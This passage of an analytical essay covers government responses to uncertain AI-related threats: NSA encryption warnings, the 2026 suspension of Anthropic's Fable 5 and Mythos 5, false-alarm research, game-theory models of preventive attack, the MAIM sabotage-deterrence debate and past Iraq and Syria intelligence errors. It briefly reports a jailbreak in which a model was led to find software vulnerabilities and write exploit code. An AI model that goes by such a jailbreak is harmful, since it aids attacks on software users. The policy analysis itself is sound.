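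There was a good reason not to wait for proof. According to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment bought now might be impossible to secure later. An adversary who stores a message today can read it once its encryption can be broken, and switching to better encryption does not protect the stored copy.

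The switch would be useful even if the warning about AI proved false, because governments already wanted protection against quantum computers. The main loss from a false alarm would be the extra cost of hurrying.

The case for the pause is less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A pause in American laboratories would not slow a foreign laboratory working independently, but it would leave less for a spy to steal, and that is worth a few weeks' delay.

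A longer delay needs a better justification. Faisal reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look at important findings. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) also reports that the agency may tighten restrictions. Evidence good enough for a short pause may not be good enough for permanent rules, and a pause without an end date can become permanent without anybody reviewing the evidence again.

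The public warning also did harm. Over about a week, rumours spread that AI was close to solving a famous mathematical problem with implications for encryption, and Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods. Independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. The NSA then demanded an immediate speed-up, and on the same day it and two other government bodies denied any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and even security experts struggled to work out how serious the danger was. By the end of the week, a US official was telling people they did not need to hoard food.

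### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Earlier in the year, the government had dealt with Anthropic much more forcefully. On 9 June the company released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that used it to defend their systems.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. These models were finished products, unlike the code-breaking the NSA was worried about, but the government was again acting on a harm that might happen.

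Officials gave more than one reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

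The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly gave a more specific reason. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

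Citing an anonymous source, Albergotti (2026) reported a third reason in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*: officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

Anthropic disputed the danger from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor, already known flaws. It later examined Amazon's report with the government. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find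 the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though others with the report could repeat the test. If the result is correct, the warning was accurate about the jailbreak but wrong about how much danger it created. Nobody has published enough evidence to judge the suspicion about Chinese access. The broader fear of foreign military use expressed in the letter is also hard to call true or false, because it concerned what somebody might do later.

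Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, argued that the government would have to justify a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. Whether they were inadequate was itself in dispute. A short investigation comparing Fable 5 with older models might have helped to settle the question. But according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury Secretary on a Thursday and the order arrived on Friday evening. Officials may have thought that each extra day would give foreign intelligence services more time with a model that was already public.

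The order was at least reversible. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, the company promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

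Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter flags harmless requests more often during routine programming, so the warning still inconveniences some customers.

### The cost of being wrong

Nineteen days without a product is a much smaller loss than a bombed data centre, but it affected many people whom nobody had accused of anything. Allied countries lost a tool they had been using for cyber defence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model and foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter asking the Commerce Department which legal powers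 it had used and how it evaluated models. Other developers would need the same information to know how to avoid such an order.

A warning can also expose whoever gave it. Amazon's role became public within two days, and another company that finds a flaw in a partner's model may now hesitate to report it. An intelligence agency that reveals an intercept to support a mistaken accusation gives up a source without stopping anything.

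People who have heard several false alarms may also ignore a real one. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the worst intelligence failures usually happen because leaders discount warnings or fail to act on them, rather than because they lack information. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but produces more false alarms, which make leaders less responsive. Betts doubted that governments could avoid this problem by always assuming the worst, because constant mobilisation is expensive and may provoke the attack it is meant to prevent.

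In the spring of 1973, Israel took costly precautions against an Egyptian attack that did not come. The head of military intelligence had considered war unlikely, so the false alarm made his judgement look better. He gave similar reassurance that autumn, and the government did not order a large call-up of reserves until the morning of 6 October, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

One case cannot show how large the effect usually is. Tornado warnings provide much more data, because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and records whether a tornado followed each one. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 to see whether tornadoes were deadlier in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false.

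Simmons and Sutter found that an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings, roughly a typical difference between areas, went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries, after allowing for other factors. False alarms and the length of warning had effects of about the same size. They concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties simply by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

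The study did not observe what people did when they heard the sirens, and later surveys disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to act. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to report taking protective action. But in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such relationship. People there thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio in their county. Those who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

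The weather research is a reason to take lost credibility seriously, but its percentages do not apply to AI. People in tornado country hear warnings often and usually learn within hours whether a tornado came. A government might receive only a few serious warnings about AI projects in a decade and never learn which were true. Taking shelter is also a minor inconvenience for a family, whereas acting against an AI project could cost billions of dollars or start a war. Leaders might therefore lose patience after fewer mistakes, as Israel's leaders arguably did.

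Another difference is that people can prevent a cyberattack or stop a dangerous AI project by responding to the warning, but they can't stop a tornado. If companies replace vulnerable encryption in time and no attack follows, some people will conclude that the NSA exaggerated. The same could happen after a successful pause in a dangerous AI project, and officials would lose credibility for a correct warning.

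Saying how likely the threatened event is may limit the damage from false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to how often participants followed the advice or how good their decisions were. Telling them the probability of freezing improved both. In VandeHei's account, at least, the AI companies warned only that they could "plausibly" break encryption, which one official might read as a 10% chance and another as 60%.

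## How watchers and suspected builders react to each other

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a project carries on the same way whoever is watching. That is close to true of a completed cyberattack. Hackers can wipe logs and plant false clues, but nothing the FBI did in 2016 could change which program had run on Sony's computers in 2014. People building an AI system, however, can respond while an investigation is going on by moving chips to a secret site, hurrying to finish before anybody acts, giving up, or inviting inspectors in. The watchers know this and adjust how readily they act, and the builders know that the watchers do so.

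Political scientists and economists have used game theory to study this problem, mostly for nuclear weapons. In several of their models, a suspect may be building a weapon, and a watcher that wants to prevent this can attack. The results depend on the models' assumptions, some of which fit nuclear weapons much better than AI.

### Attacking for fear of a fait accompli

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, ask when one state will attack another to stop it from growing stronger. In their basic model, the suspect first decides whether to arm, which costs it something immediately and makes it stronger later. The watcher does not see this decision, but if the suspect is arming, the watcher gets an alarm with some fixed probability. There are no false alarms, so an alarm proves that the suspect is arming. If there is no alarm, either the suspect is not arming or the watcher failed to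 detect it. The watcher then either attacks or offers the suspect a share of whatever they are disputing. If there is no war, a suspect that armed can demand a larger share in the next round.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, there would be no war if the watcher could see everything. Either the new weapons would matter too little to fight over, or the suspect would not arm because it would know that it would be attacked before it gained anything. When arming can go unseen, the suspect may hope to finish before the watcher can react. The watcher knows this, so it is not fully reassured when it sees no sign of arming, and it may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro use the model to explain the US invasion of Iraq.

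Suppose the suspect would gain 10 from the shift in power (S) and the watcher would lose 10. The watcher loses 4 in a war (W), and the suspect spends 3 on arming (C). If the watcher attacks, the suspect loses only what it spent on arming, because the watcher never offers the suspect more in peacetime than the suspect could get by fighting. After an alarm, the watcher attacks, since losing 4 is better than losing 10. Without an alarm, it attacks if it thinks the chance that the suspect is arming is above 4 ÷ 10, or 40%.

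With a 50% chance of detection, neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the watcher never attacked after silence, the suspect would always arm. If the suspect always armed, the watcher would always attack, and then arming would be pointless. Both sides therefore have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour, the probabilities are as follows, where d is the chance of detecting arming:

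chance that the suspect arms = 1 ÷ (d + (1 − d) × S ÷ W)

chance that the watcher attacks after silence = 1 − C ÷ ((1 − d) × S)

| Chance of detecting arming | Suspect arms | Watcher attacks after silence | Chance of war | Share of wars against an innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 57% | 63% | 46% |
| 50% | 57% | 40% | 57% | 30% |
| 60% | 63% | 25% | 53% | 18% |
| 70% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

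As detection improves, war becomes less likely and a smaller share of wars are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro prove that this holds generally in their model. But as the chance of detection rises from 30% to 60%, the suspect also arms more often, because the watcher is more reassured when it detects nothing and so attacks less readily. At 70%, the suspect stops arming. It then has only a 30% chance of gaining 10, so its expected gain is 3, which is no more than it would have to spend.

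That 70% depends on how much the shift in power is worth. If it were worth 100 instead of 10, the watcher would need a 97% chance of detection to deter the suspect, and it would attack on a suspicion of only 4% even after detecting nothing. People who worry about superintelligence expect it to bring an enormous shift in power. If they are right, a moderately good detection system would leave builders tempted to proceed and watchers ready to attack on very little suspicion.

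### Waiting until success seems close

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the suspect has the weapon by the next round if nobody stops it. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a programme that progresses unevenly over time and that the watcher glimpses only occasionally. An earlier version, which Coe wrote with Bas and which appears in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe, 2012), divided the programme into two stages.

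In each period the watcher either attacks or makes an offer, and the suspect then decides whether to work on the weapon. Work on either stage may fail, so neither side can predict when the programme will advance. The watcher sometimes learns which stage the suspect has reached, but often learns nothing. Once the suspect has the weapon, everybody knows, for instance because the suspect has tested one.

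Unless an agreement rewards restraint, the suspect always works on the weapon, since in this model the work has no downside and success brings better offers. The watcher mainly decides when to attack. War is destructive, and a programme may be stuck in its first stage for years. If the watcher would not attack even a programme it knew was in the final stage, it will never attack. Otherwise it usually waits until it learns that the final stage has begun or becomes too suspicious to wait.

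A watcher's suspicion grows the longer it goes without news. Suppose the suspect has a 30% chance each year of completing the first stage and a 10% chance of completing the second, which is the final one. After one year without news, the watcher should put the chance that the programme is in its final stage at 28%, rising to 60% after three years and 77% after five. A reliable report that the programme is still in the first stage returns the estimate to zero. If the final stage is easier, with a 50% chance of success each year, the estimate never rises above 43%, because a suspect that had reached that stage would probably have finished.

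The same two states can therefore end up at war or at peace largely by luck. The suspect may succeed much sooner than the watcher expected, as Coe thinks the Soviet programme of 1945 to 1949 did. The watcher may discover the final stage and attack at once. Or it may hear nothing, prepare for war, and then stand down when a reassuring report arrives, only for its suspicion to start growing again.

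A "mistaken" war here is one in which the suspect was trying to build a weapon and the watcher was wrong only about how far it had got. This is a narrower meaning than in Debs and Monteiro's model. Someone watching a suspected AI project could misjudge its progress in the same way, or could be wrong that the project exists at all.

Bas and Coe find that slowing a programme can make it more likely to succeed. A slower programme seems less urgent, so the watcher puts off its attack and may give the builder more time than the slowdown took away. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of their article, includes sabotage among the policies that may backfire. By the same reasoning, a builder gains from hurrying only if the watcher doesn't notice. In Coe's simulations, when the watcher expects the first stage to go quickly, it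 attacks so much earlier that the programme is less likely to succeed.

Better monitoring can have a similar effect. If news is rare, a small improvement in monitoring may persuade the watcher to wait for more news, and the suspect may finish building in the meantime. Coe still considered better intelligence good for the watcher overall, partly because it makes mistaken wars much rarer.

A suspect may even want the watcher to see some of its progress. In the model, the two sides can agree to stop a programme only if the watcher would otherwise attack, because the benefit they divide comes from avoiding a war. The suspect may be able to get better terms once the programme has advanced. Coe suggests that some states might start a programme mainly in the hope of winning concessions for ending it, and that the prospect of a generous deal later can undermine an earlier one. A country that hoped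 to get foreign chips in return for halting an AI project would have a similar reason to advertise its progress.

### Why an innocent suspect might refuse inspection

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) examines why a suspect with nothing to hide might still refuse inspection. In its model, the suspect can build a weapon or not, and if it doesn't, it can let inspectors confirm that. Some suspects lose fairly little by accepting inspection. Others would rather suffer a limited attack, perhaps because inspection would make their rulers lose face at home. The watcher cannot tell which kind of suspect it faces. If the suspect refuses inspection, the watcher consults its intelligence service, whose report is right with a known probability, and then decides whether to attack.

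Consider a suspect that would never accept inspection. Suppose it values building undisturbed at 10, living in peace without a weapon at 4, suffering an attack while innocent at 2, and suffering one while building at 0. The watcher considers attacking an innocent suspect and missing a builder equally bad, so it attacks when it thinks guilt more likely than not. The model then gives these results:

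| Accuracy of intelligence | Suspect builds | Chance of guilt after a report of a weapon | Watcher attacks after a report of a weapon | Watcher attacks after a report of no weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% | 29% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 68% | 0% |

The watcher is more cautious when its intelligence is better. It attacks an innocent suspect 57% of the time when its intelligence is 60% accurate, but only 7% of the time when it is 90% accurate. Yet a report of a weapon is more convincing when it comes from a less accurate intelligence service. A suspect that expects a more accurate service to catch it seldom builds, so a larger share of that service's reports of weapons are false.

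The earlier example of 200 data centres assumed a fixed number of violators. If operators know how good the inspectors' test is, a better test would deter some violations. With fewer violators to find, its alarms might be no more trustworthy than before.

When intelligence is poor, the watcher sometimes attacks a suspect that has no weapon, an outcome Jelnov and colleagues call tragic. The suspect has refused inspection, and the watcher does not trust the correct report that there is no weapon.

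A sequel, *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), adds suspects that would welcome a mistaken attack because it would bring them support at home and sympathy abroad. Such a suspect does not want to prove its innocence. Even a watcher with almost perfect intelligence may then attack an innocent country.

Concealment can also hurt the suspect. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) models a suspect that can jam the watcher's intelligence if it is building a weapon. The watcher knows how good the jammer is, so it puts less trust in a report of no weapon and attacks more readily. A better jammer therefore leaves the suspect worse off and more likely to accept inspection instead. The suspect would do best to give up the jammer if it could prove that it had. AI developers who became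 known for disguising their training runs might likewise find that nobody believed a meter reading that cleared them.

An innocent AI company might refuse an inspection because the inspector could pass its training methods to a competitor. A regime that treated refusal as proof of guilt would be hardest on companies with valuable secrets, whether or not they had broken any rules.

### The dispute over MAIM

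MAIM relies on threats of sabotage, so it works only if rivals can recognise a bid for superintelligence and stop it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the case that Hendrycks made with Schmidt and Wang. Frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that builders cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, so a well-resourced state could learn their secrets. A powerful state could also block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

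Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. They write that, by most projections, such a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could see each other's progress well enough. Citing the surprise over DeepSeek, Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides to progress. Rivals could also raise a false alarm, for example if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistook this for a race to superintelligence.

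Arnold also thinks progress could be too quick for spies to follow. A state that feared it had only days left would have to attack or risk losing everything. Its rival would know this and might attack first. Development is spread over at least a dozen American laboratories and several more in Europe, some with many sites. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that AI tools could one day help to verify scattered projects, but Arnold pointed out that those tools did not yet exist.

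Arnold's remaining objection is that watching could itself lead to conflict. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its work too, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring like theft. It may become more secretive or spread false information to seem further behind than it is.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A country under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming and knows who sent them, and its own missiles will almost certainly get through. AI development has no equivalent of a launch, and a country could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Rivals might also hesitate to sabotage an American project, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States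 could reject MAIM altogether by protecting its data centres, hiding its progress and threatening massive retaliation.

MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, also wants states to stop superintelligence, but its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that Hendrycks and colleagues are wrong to draw the red line at fully automated research, which is about the last point at which a rival could react. A new model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too, so rivals could not easily tell acceptable progress from dangerous progress.

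MIRI also finds the argument for transparency circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would rather draw the line at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to monitor. This would delay some of the benefits of AI.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Frightened states with poor information would spy on and sabotage each other anyway. Talks about red lines, an agreed ladder of escalation and more transparency would make that less dangerous. They also think a red line can be vague and still be useful. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response,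 but rivals still seem reluctant to test that threshold.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, meaning identification of the saboteur. A developer who expects sabotage has less reason to start, no matter who might carry it out. But the saboteur still has to identify a dangerous project, and most of the objections are about how to do that.

The reply is persuasive about the dangers of a race, but less so about whether threats of sabotage would reduce them while rivals are still poor at detecting each other's projects. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the possibility of attack prevents war when detection is good enough, but leads to wars when detection is worse, some against innocent suspects. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this point, since the more stable forms of MAIM they describe include verification.

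They also suggest that a state which dismissed demands for transparency and protected its projects against sabotage would amply confirm its belligerent intentions. This inference seems too quick, because guards and better computer security also keep out thieves, and a company with valuable models would want them even if it did not intend to dominate anyone.

### A finish line, visible progress and a lasting setback

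In the nuclear models, everybody can recognise a finished weapon, but AI has no equivalent of a test explosion. A developer could reach a dangerous capability without telling anyone, and might not be sure that it had. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own research, relied on a forecast when it declared that its threshold for faster AI progress had been met.

A watcher who cannot see when a project finishes loses a useful clue. In Bas and Coe's model, each year without a test shows that the suspect has not finished. In the example with the easier final stage, the suspect has a 73% chance of finishing within five years. After five years, a watcher without that clue or any other information would have to allow for a 73% chance that it was already too late to attack.

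The idea of a period of visible progress applies better to AI, at least for large projects, because builders need time to gather chips and power. The last steps may be much harder to follow. Coe's simulations assume that a state needs at least a few months to organise an attack and that each stage of a nuclear programme takes two years or more on average, except in the fastest cases. An intelligence recursion that lasted only a few months would leave hardly any time to wait for better evidence.

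Coe notes that if a programme is likely enough to jump straight from the early stage to a finished weapon, the watcher attacks at the beginning. This supports MIRI's preference for an early red line, but an early line also puts more innocent parties under suspicion.

Finally, an attack has to delay the suspect long enough to justify the harm of a war. In a longer version of their model, Debs and Monteiro assume that an attack prevents the suspect from arming for a fixed number of periods. A patient watcher in effect spreads the harm of the war over the delay. Suppose a war does 12 units of harm and the rival's new capability would do the watcher 2 units of harm a year. Spread over a three-year delay, the war does 4 units of harm a year, which is more than the capability would do, but over a ten-year delay it does only 1.2. If attacks cause too short a delay and detection is poor, the watcher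 lets the suspect arm.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would delay an AI project for long. If someone corrupts a training run, the developers can go back to the last good copy of the model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises, teams playing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but didn't stop them. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

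A delay might be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who hope MAIM can hold off superintelligence for some years while states work out a more verifiable arrangement. But as in Bas and Coe's model, sabotage that slowed a project might also make it seem less urgent, and rivals might relax before reaching an agreement.

Each nuclear model also has only one builder. In Bas and Coe's model, the watcher already has the weapon, so what it learns about the suspect gives it no reason to speed up its own programme. Under MAIM, the United States and China would each be building and watching at the same time. Accurate intelligence might reassure a state that was ahead, but it might lead a state that was behind to rush its own project or sabotage its rival's.

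## What past accusations against unfinished weapons programmes show

Governments have often had to judge unfinished projects that they suspected of producing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In a few cases, someone later gained access to the building, ship or archives, so what officials believed can be compared with what was there.

Five well-known examples are Iraq in 1990 and in 2002, a Syrian building, a North Korean tunnel complex and a Chinese cargo ship. Several are well known because somebody was wrong. The list leaves out accurate warnings that led to quiet diplomacy, suspicions that analysts dropped, and programmes that nobody has discovered. It can therefore show how particular mistakes happened and what their consequences were, but not how often such accusations are mistaken.

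### Iraq before 1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American and British analysts had little evidence for estimating how soon it could build a nuclear bomb. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official US inquiry published in 2005, the Americans had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme and concluded that Iraq probably would not have a bomb until the late 1990s.

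Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, estimated that Iraq would need at least three years to start producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb) and another year to have enough for one weapon. The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), by a Committee of Privy Counsellors chaired by Lord Butler, noted that this estimate wrongly assumed Iraq was enriching uranium only with centrifuges.

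British analysts also considered whether Iraq could take fuel from its civil reactors, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting, and try to turn it into a single bomb. There were some signs that Saddam Hussein had ordered this, but the analysts thought the technical problems "virtually insurmountable" in the time available. When an IAEA inspection in November found nothing missing, they saw no reason to doubt that finding.

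The United States and its allies went to war with Iraq in January 1991 to free Kuwait, not because of these estimates, though they bombed nearly all of Iraq's key nuclear facilities during the war.

Inspectors who arrived after the war found a much larger programme than anyone had expected. Iraq had investigated four ways of enriching uranium and got furthest with one that used electromagnets. In September 1991, an IAEA team found many documents about the weapons work. British analysts concluded that Iraq could have had its first bomb by 1993 if the war had not interrupted the programme.

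Iraq had also tried the short cut. It admitted in 1995 that it had begun a crash programme in August 1990 to build a bomb within a year. It claimed to have given up because the IAEA would have noticed, although it did not have enough fissile material anyway. The November inspection was therefore right about the reactor fuel, but the rest of the programme was elsewhere. Roberts (2012) explains in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* that until then the IAEA had understood its job as checking only the facilities that states declared.

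This false negative did little direct harm, but only because Iraq invaded Kuwait for reasons unrelated to its nuclear programme. Without that war, Iraq might have had a bomb years before the Americans expected one.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In 1997 American analysts agreed that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce fissile material once it restarted its programme. They had no firm evidence that it had restarted, but six years after the Gulf War they could not tell whether that period had already begun. UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, so even less information came out. As in Bas and Coe's model of preventive war, the analysts became more suspicious partly because they lacked information.

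In 2001, intelligence reports indicated that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employs the US government's main nuclear experts, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be bodies for artillery rockets. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 about rockets that used tubes of the same material and exactly the same dimensions. But the US Army's experts on conventional weapons thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident in its view.

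All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. According to the WMD Commission, many analysts took this as evidence that Iraq was restarting its programme. They also knew that Iraq was looking for magnets, machine tools and balancing machines, and had brought together many scientists from the old programme. All the equipment was dual use. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still judged from the other signs that the nuclear programme had restarted.

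In October 2002, US intelligence agencies jointly judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They added that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. British analysts were more cautious about the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy, noting that no definitive intelligence linked them to a nuclear programme.

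The Committee of Privy Counsellors praised British assessments of Iraq's nuclear capabilities as balanced, but found that those of its chemical and biological weapons had tended towards the worst case. It also criticised the dossier the government published in September 2002. The original assessments had warned ministers how limited some of the intelligence was, but the dossier did not make those warnings clear to the public.

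UN inspectors returned to Iraq that autumn. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, and other inspections mostly found nothing. The British committee was surprised that policymakers and intelligence officials did not reconsider the intelligence in early 2003 as these results came in. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded in March.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that its ability to restart the programme had declined ever since. It found no biological weapons stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. Saddam had still been interested in restarting nuclear work if sanctions ended, so the suspicion about his intentions was partly right.

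The Survey Group thought rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. The CIA had been impressed by the tubes' tight specifications, which seemed unnecessary for a rocket. But Iraq's rockets were inaccurate, and the engineers, whose boss demanded quick results, had no time to find out why. They tightened some of the specifications and hoped this would help. An outside analyst could hardly have guessed that reason.

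Well over 100,000 people died in the Iraq war and the violence that followed. Iraq's alleged weapons were the main public justification for the war, though faulty intelligence was not its only cause. The British government, for example, also wanted to act because it thought Iraq was defying the United Nations. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* concluded that the world's three best intelligence services had been unable to provide the accurate information needed to act in the absence of an imminent threat.

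### How the first mistake affected the second

The WMD Commission faulted analysts for letting their suspicion of Iraq harden into a presumption, not for the suspicion itself. Iraq had used chemical weapons and successfully hidden a nuclear programme, which justified a fairly high base rate. But the commission said analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. When Iraq said the aluminium tubes it had sought were for rockets, the CIA thought this was probably a "cover story".

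Fear of repeating the earlier mistake contributed to this. In 2002, analysts worried that they might face "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". In Britain, the Committee of Privy Counsellors also noticed an "over-reaction to previous errors", and found that past underestimates had affected later assessments for longer than past overestimates had.

British analysts had at least one large overestimate to learn from. In November 1990, based on a single report, they estimated that Iraq had between 15,000 and 22,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Before the war began they cut the estimate to between 6,000 and 10,000 tonnes. Iraq later declared that it had made 3,859 tonnes over the whole programme and used most of it against Iran, though inspectors could not fully verify this.

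An inspection that finds nothing should reduce suspicion, though by less if the country is good at hiding things. Suppose analysts think it 70% likely that a country has a secret programme, which would escape any one inspection 60% of the time, and that an innocent country would always pass. The probability of a programme should fall to 58% after one inspection that finds nothing, and to 34% after three independent ones. Analysts who instead treat each failed search as proof of better concealment cannot learn from inspections that the programme doesn't exist.

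Better spies might not have settled the matter in Iraq. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop the nuclear work and destroy the other weapons. The WMD Commission thought doubts would have remained even if one of them had talked to the Americans.

### The reactor at Al Kibar

In April 2008, US intelligence officials briefed reporters on a building that Israel had bombed in the Syrian desert seven months earlier. They separated what they had evidence for from what they had inferred, a practice one of them attributed to lessons from "previous experience". The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), shows unusually clearly how confidence can vary within a single accusation.

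The Americans had picked up signs of cooperation between Syria and North Korean nuclear organisations since 2001, and by 2005 they had some idea of the region involved. Satellite photographs then showed a large building near the Euphrates, already complete on the outside, with no visible cooling system, ventilation or heavy electrical supply to suggest a reactor.

In spring 2007 the Americans obtained dozens of ground-level photographs, some taken inside the building during construction. They showed a reactor vessel with control-rod tubes arranged much like those in North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to the building in the satellite images.

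When Israel attacked, the officials' confidence in their four main conclusions was as follows.

| Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium |
| The reactor was for a nuclear weapons programme | Low |

The officials reached the last conclusion mostly by elimination. The reactor had no power lines, and Syria already had facilities better suited to research. The officials could think of no reason to build it except to make plutonium, and no reason for Syria to take such an expensive risk except to make weapons. But they had found no weapons design work and no plant in the area for extracting plutonium from used fuel. When a reporter remarked that the project made no sense without such a plant, an official agreed.

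They nevertheless told President Bush that the reactor was for weapons. One official explained that "low confidence" meant they had less evidence, not that they were less sure. In public, the White House said in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) that it had "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

This use of "confidence" makes it hard to apply a standard of proof, because "low confidence" might mean a probability of 40% or 90%. The amount of evidence also matters, because an estimate based on very little is more likely to change with further investigation. That can be a reason to wait if there is time.

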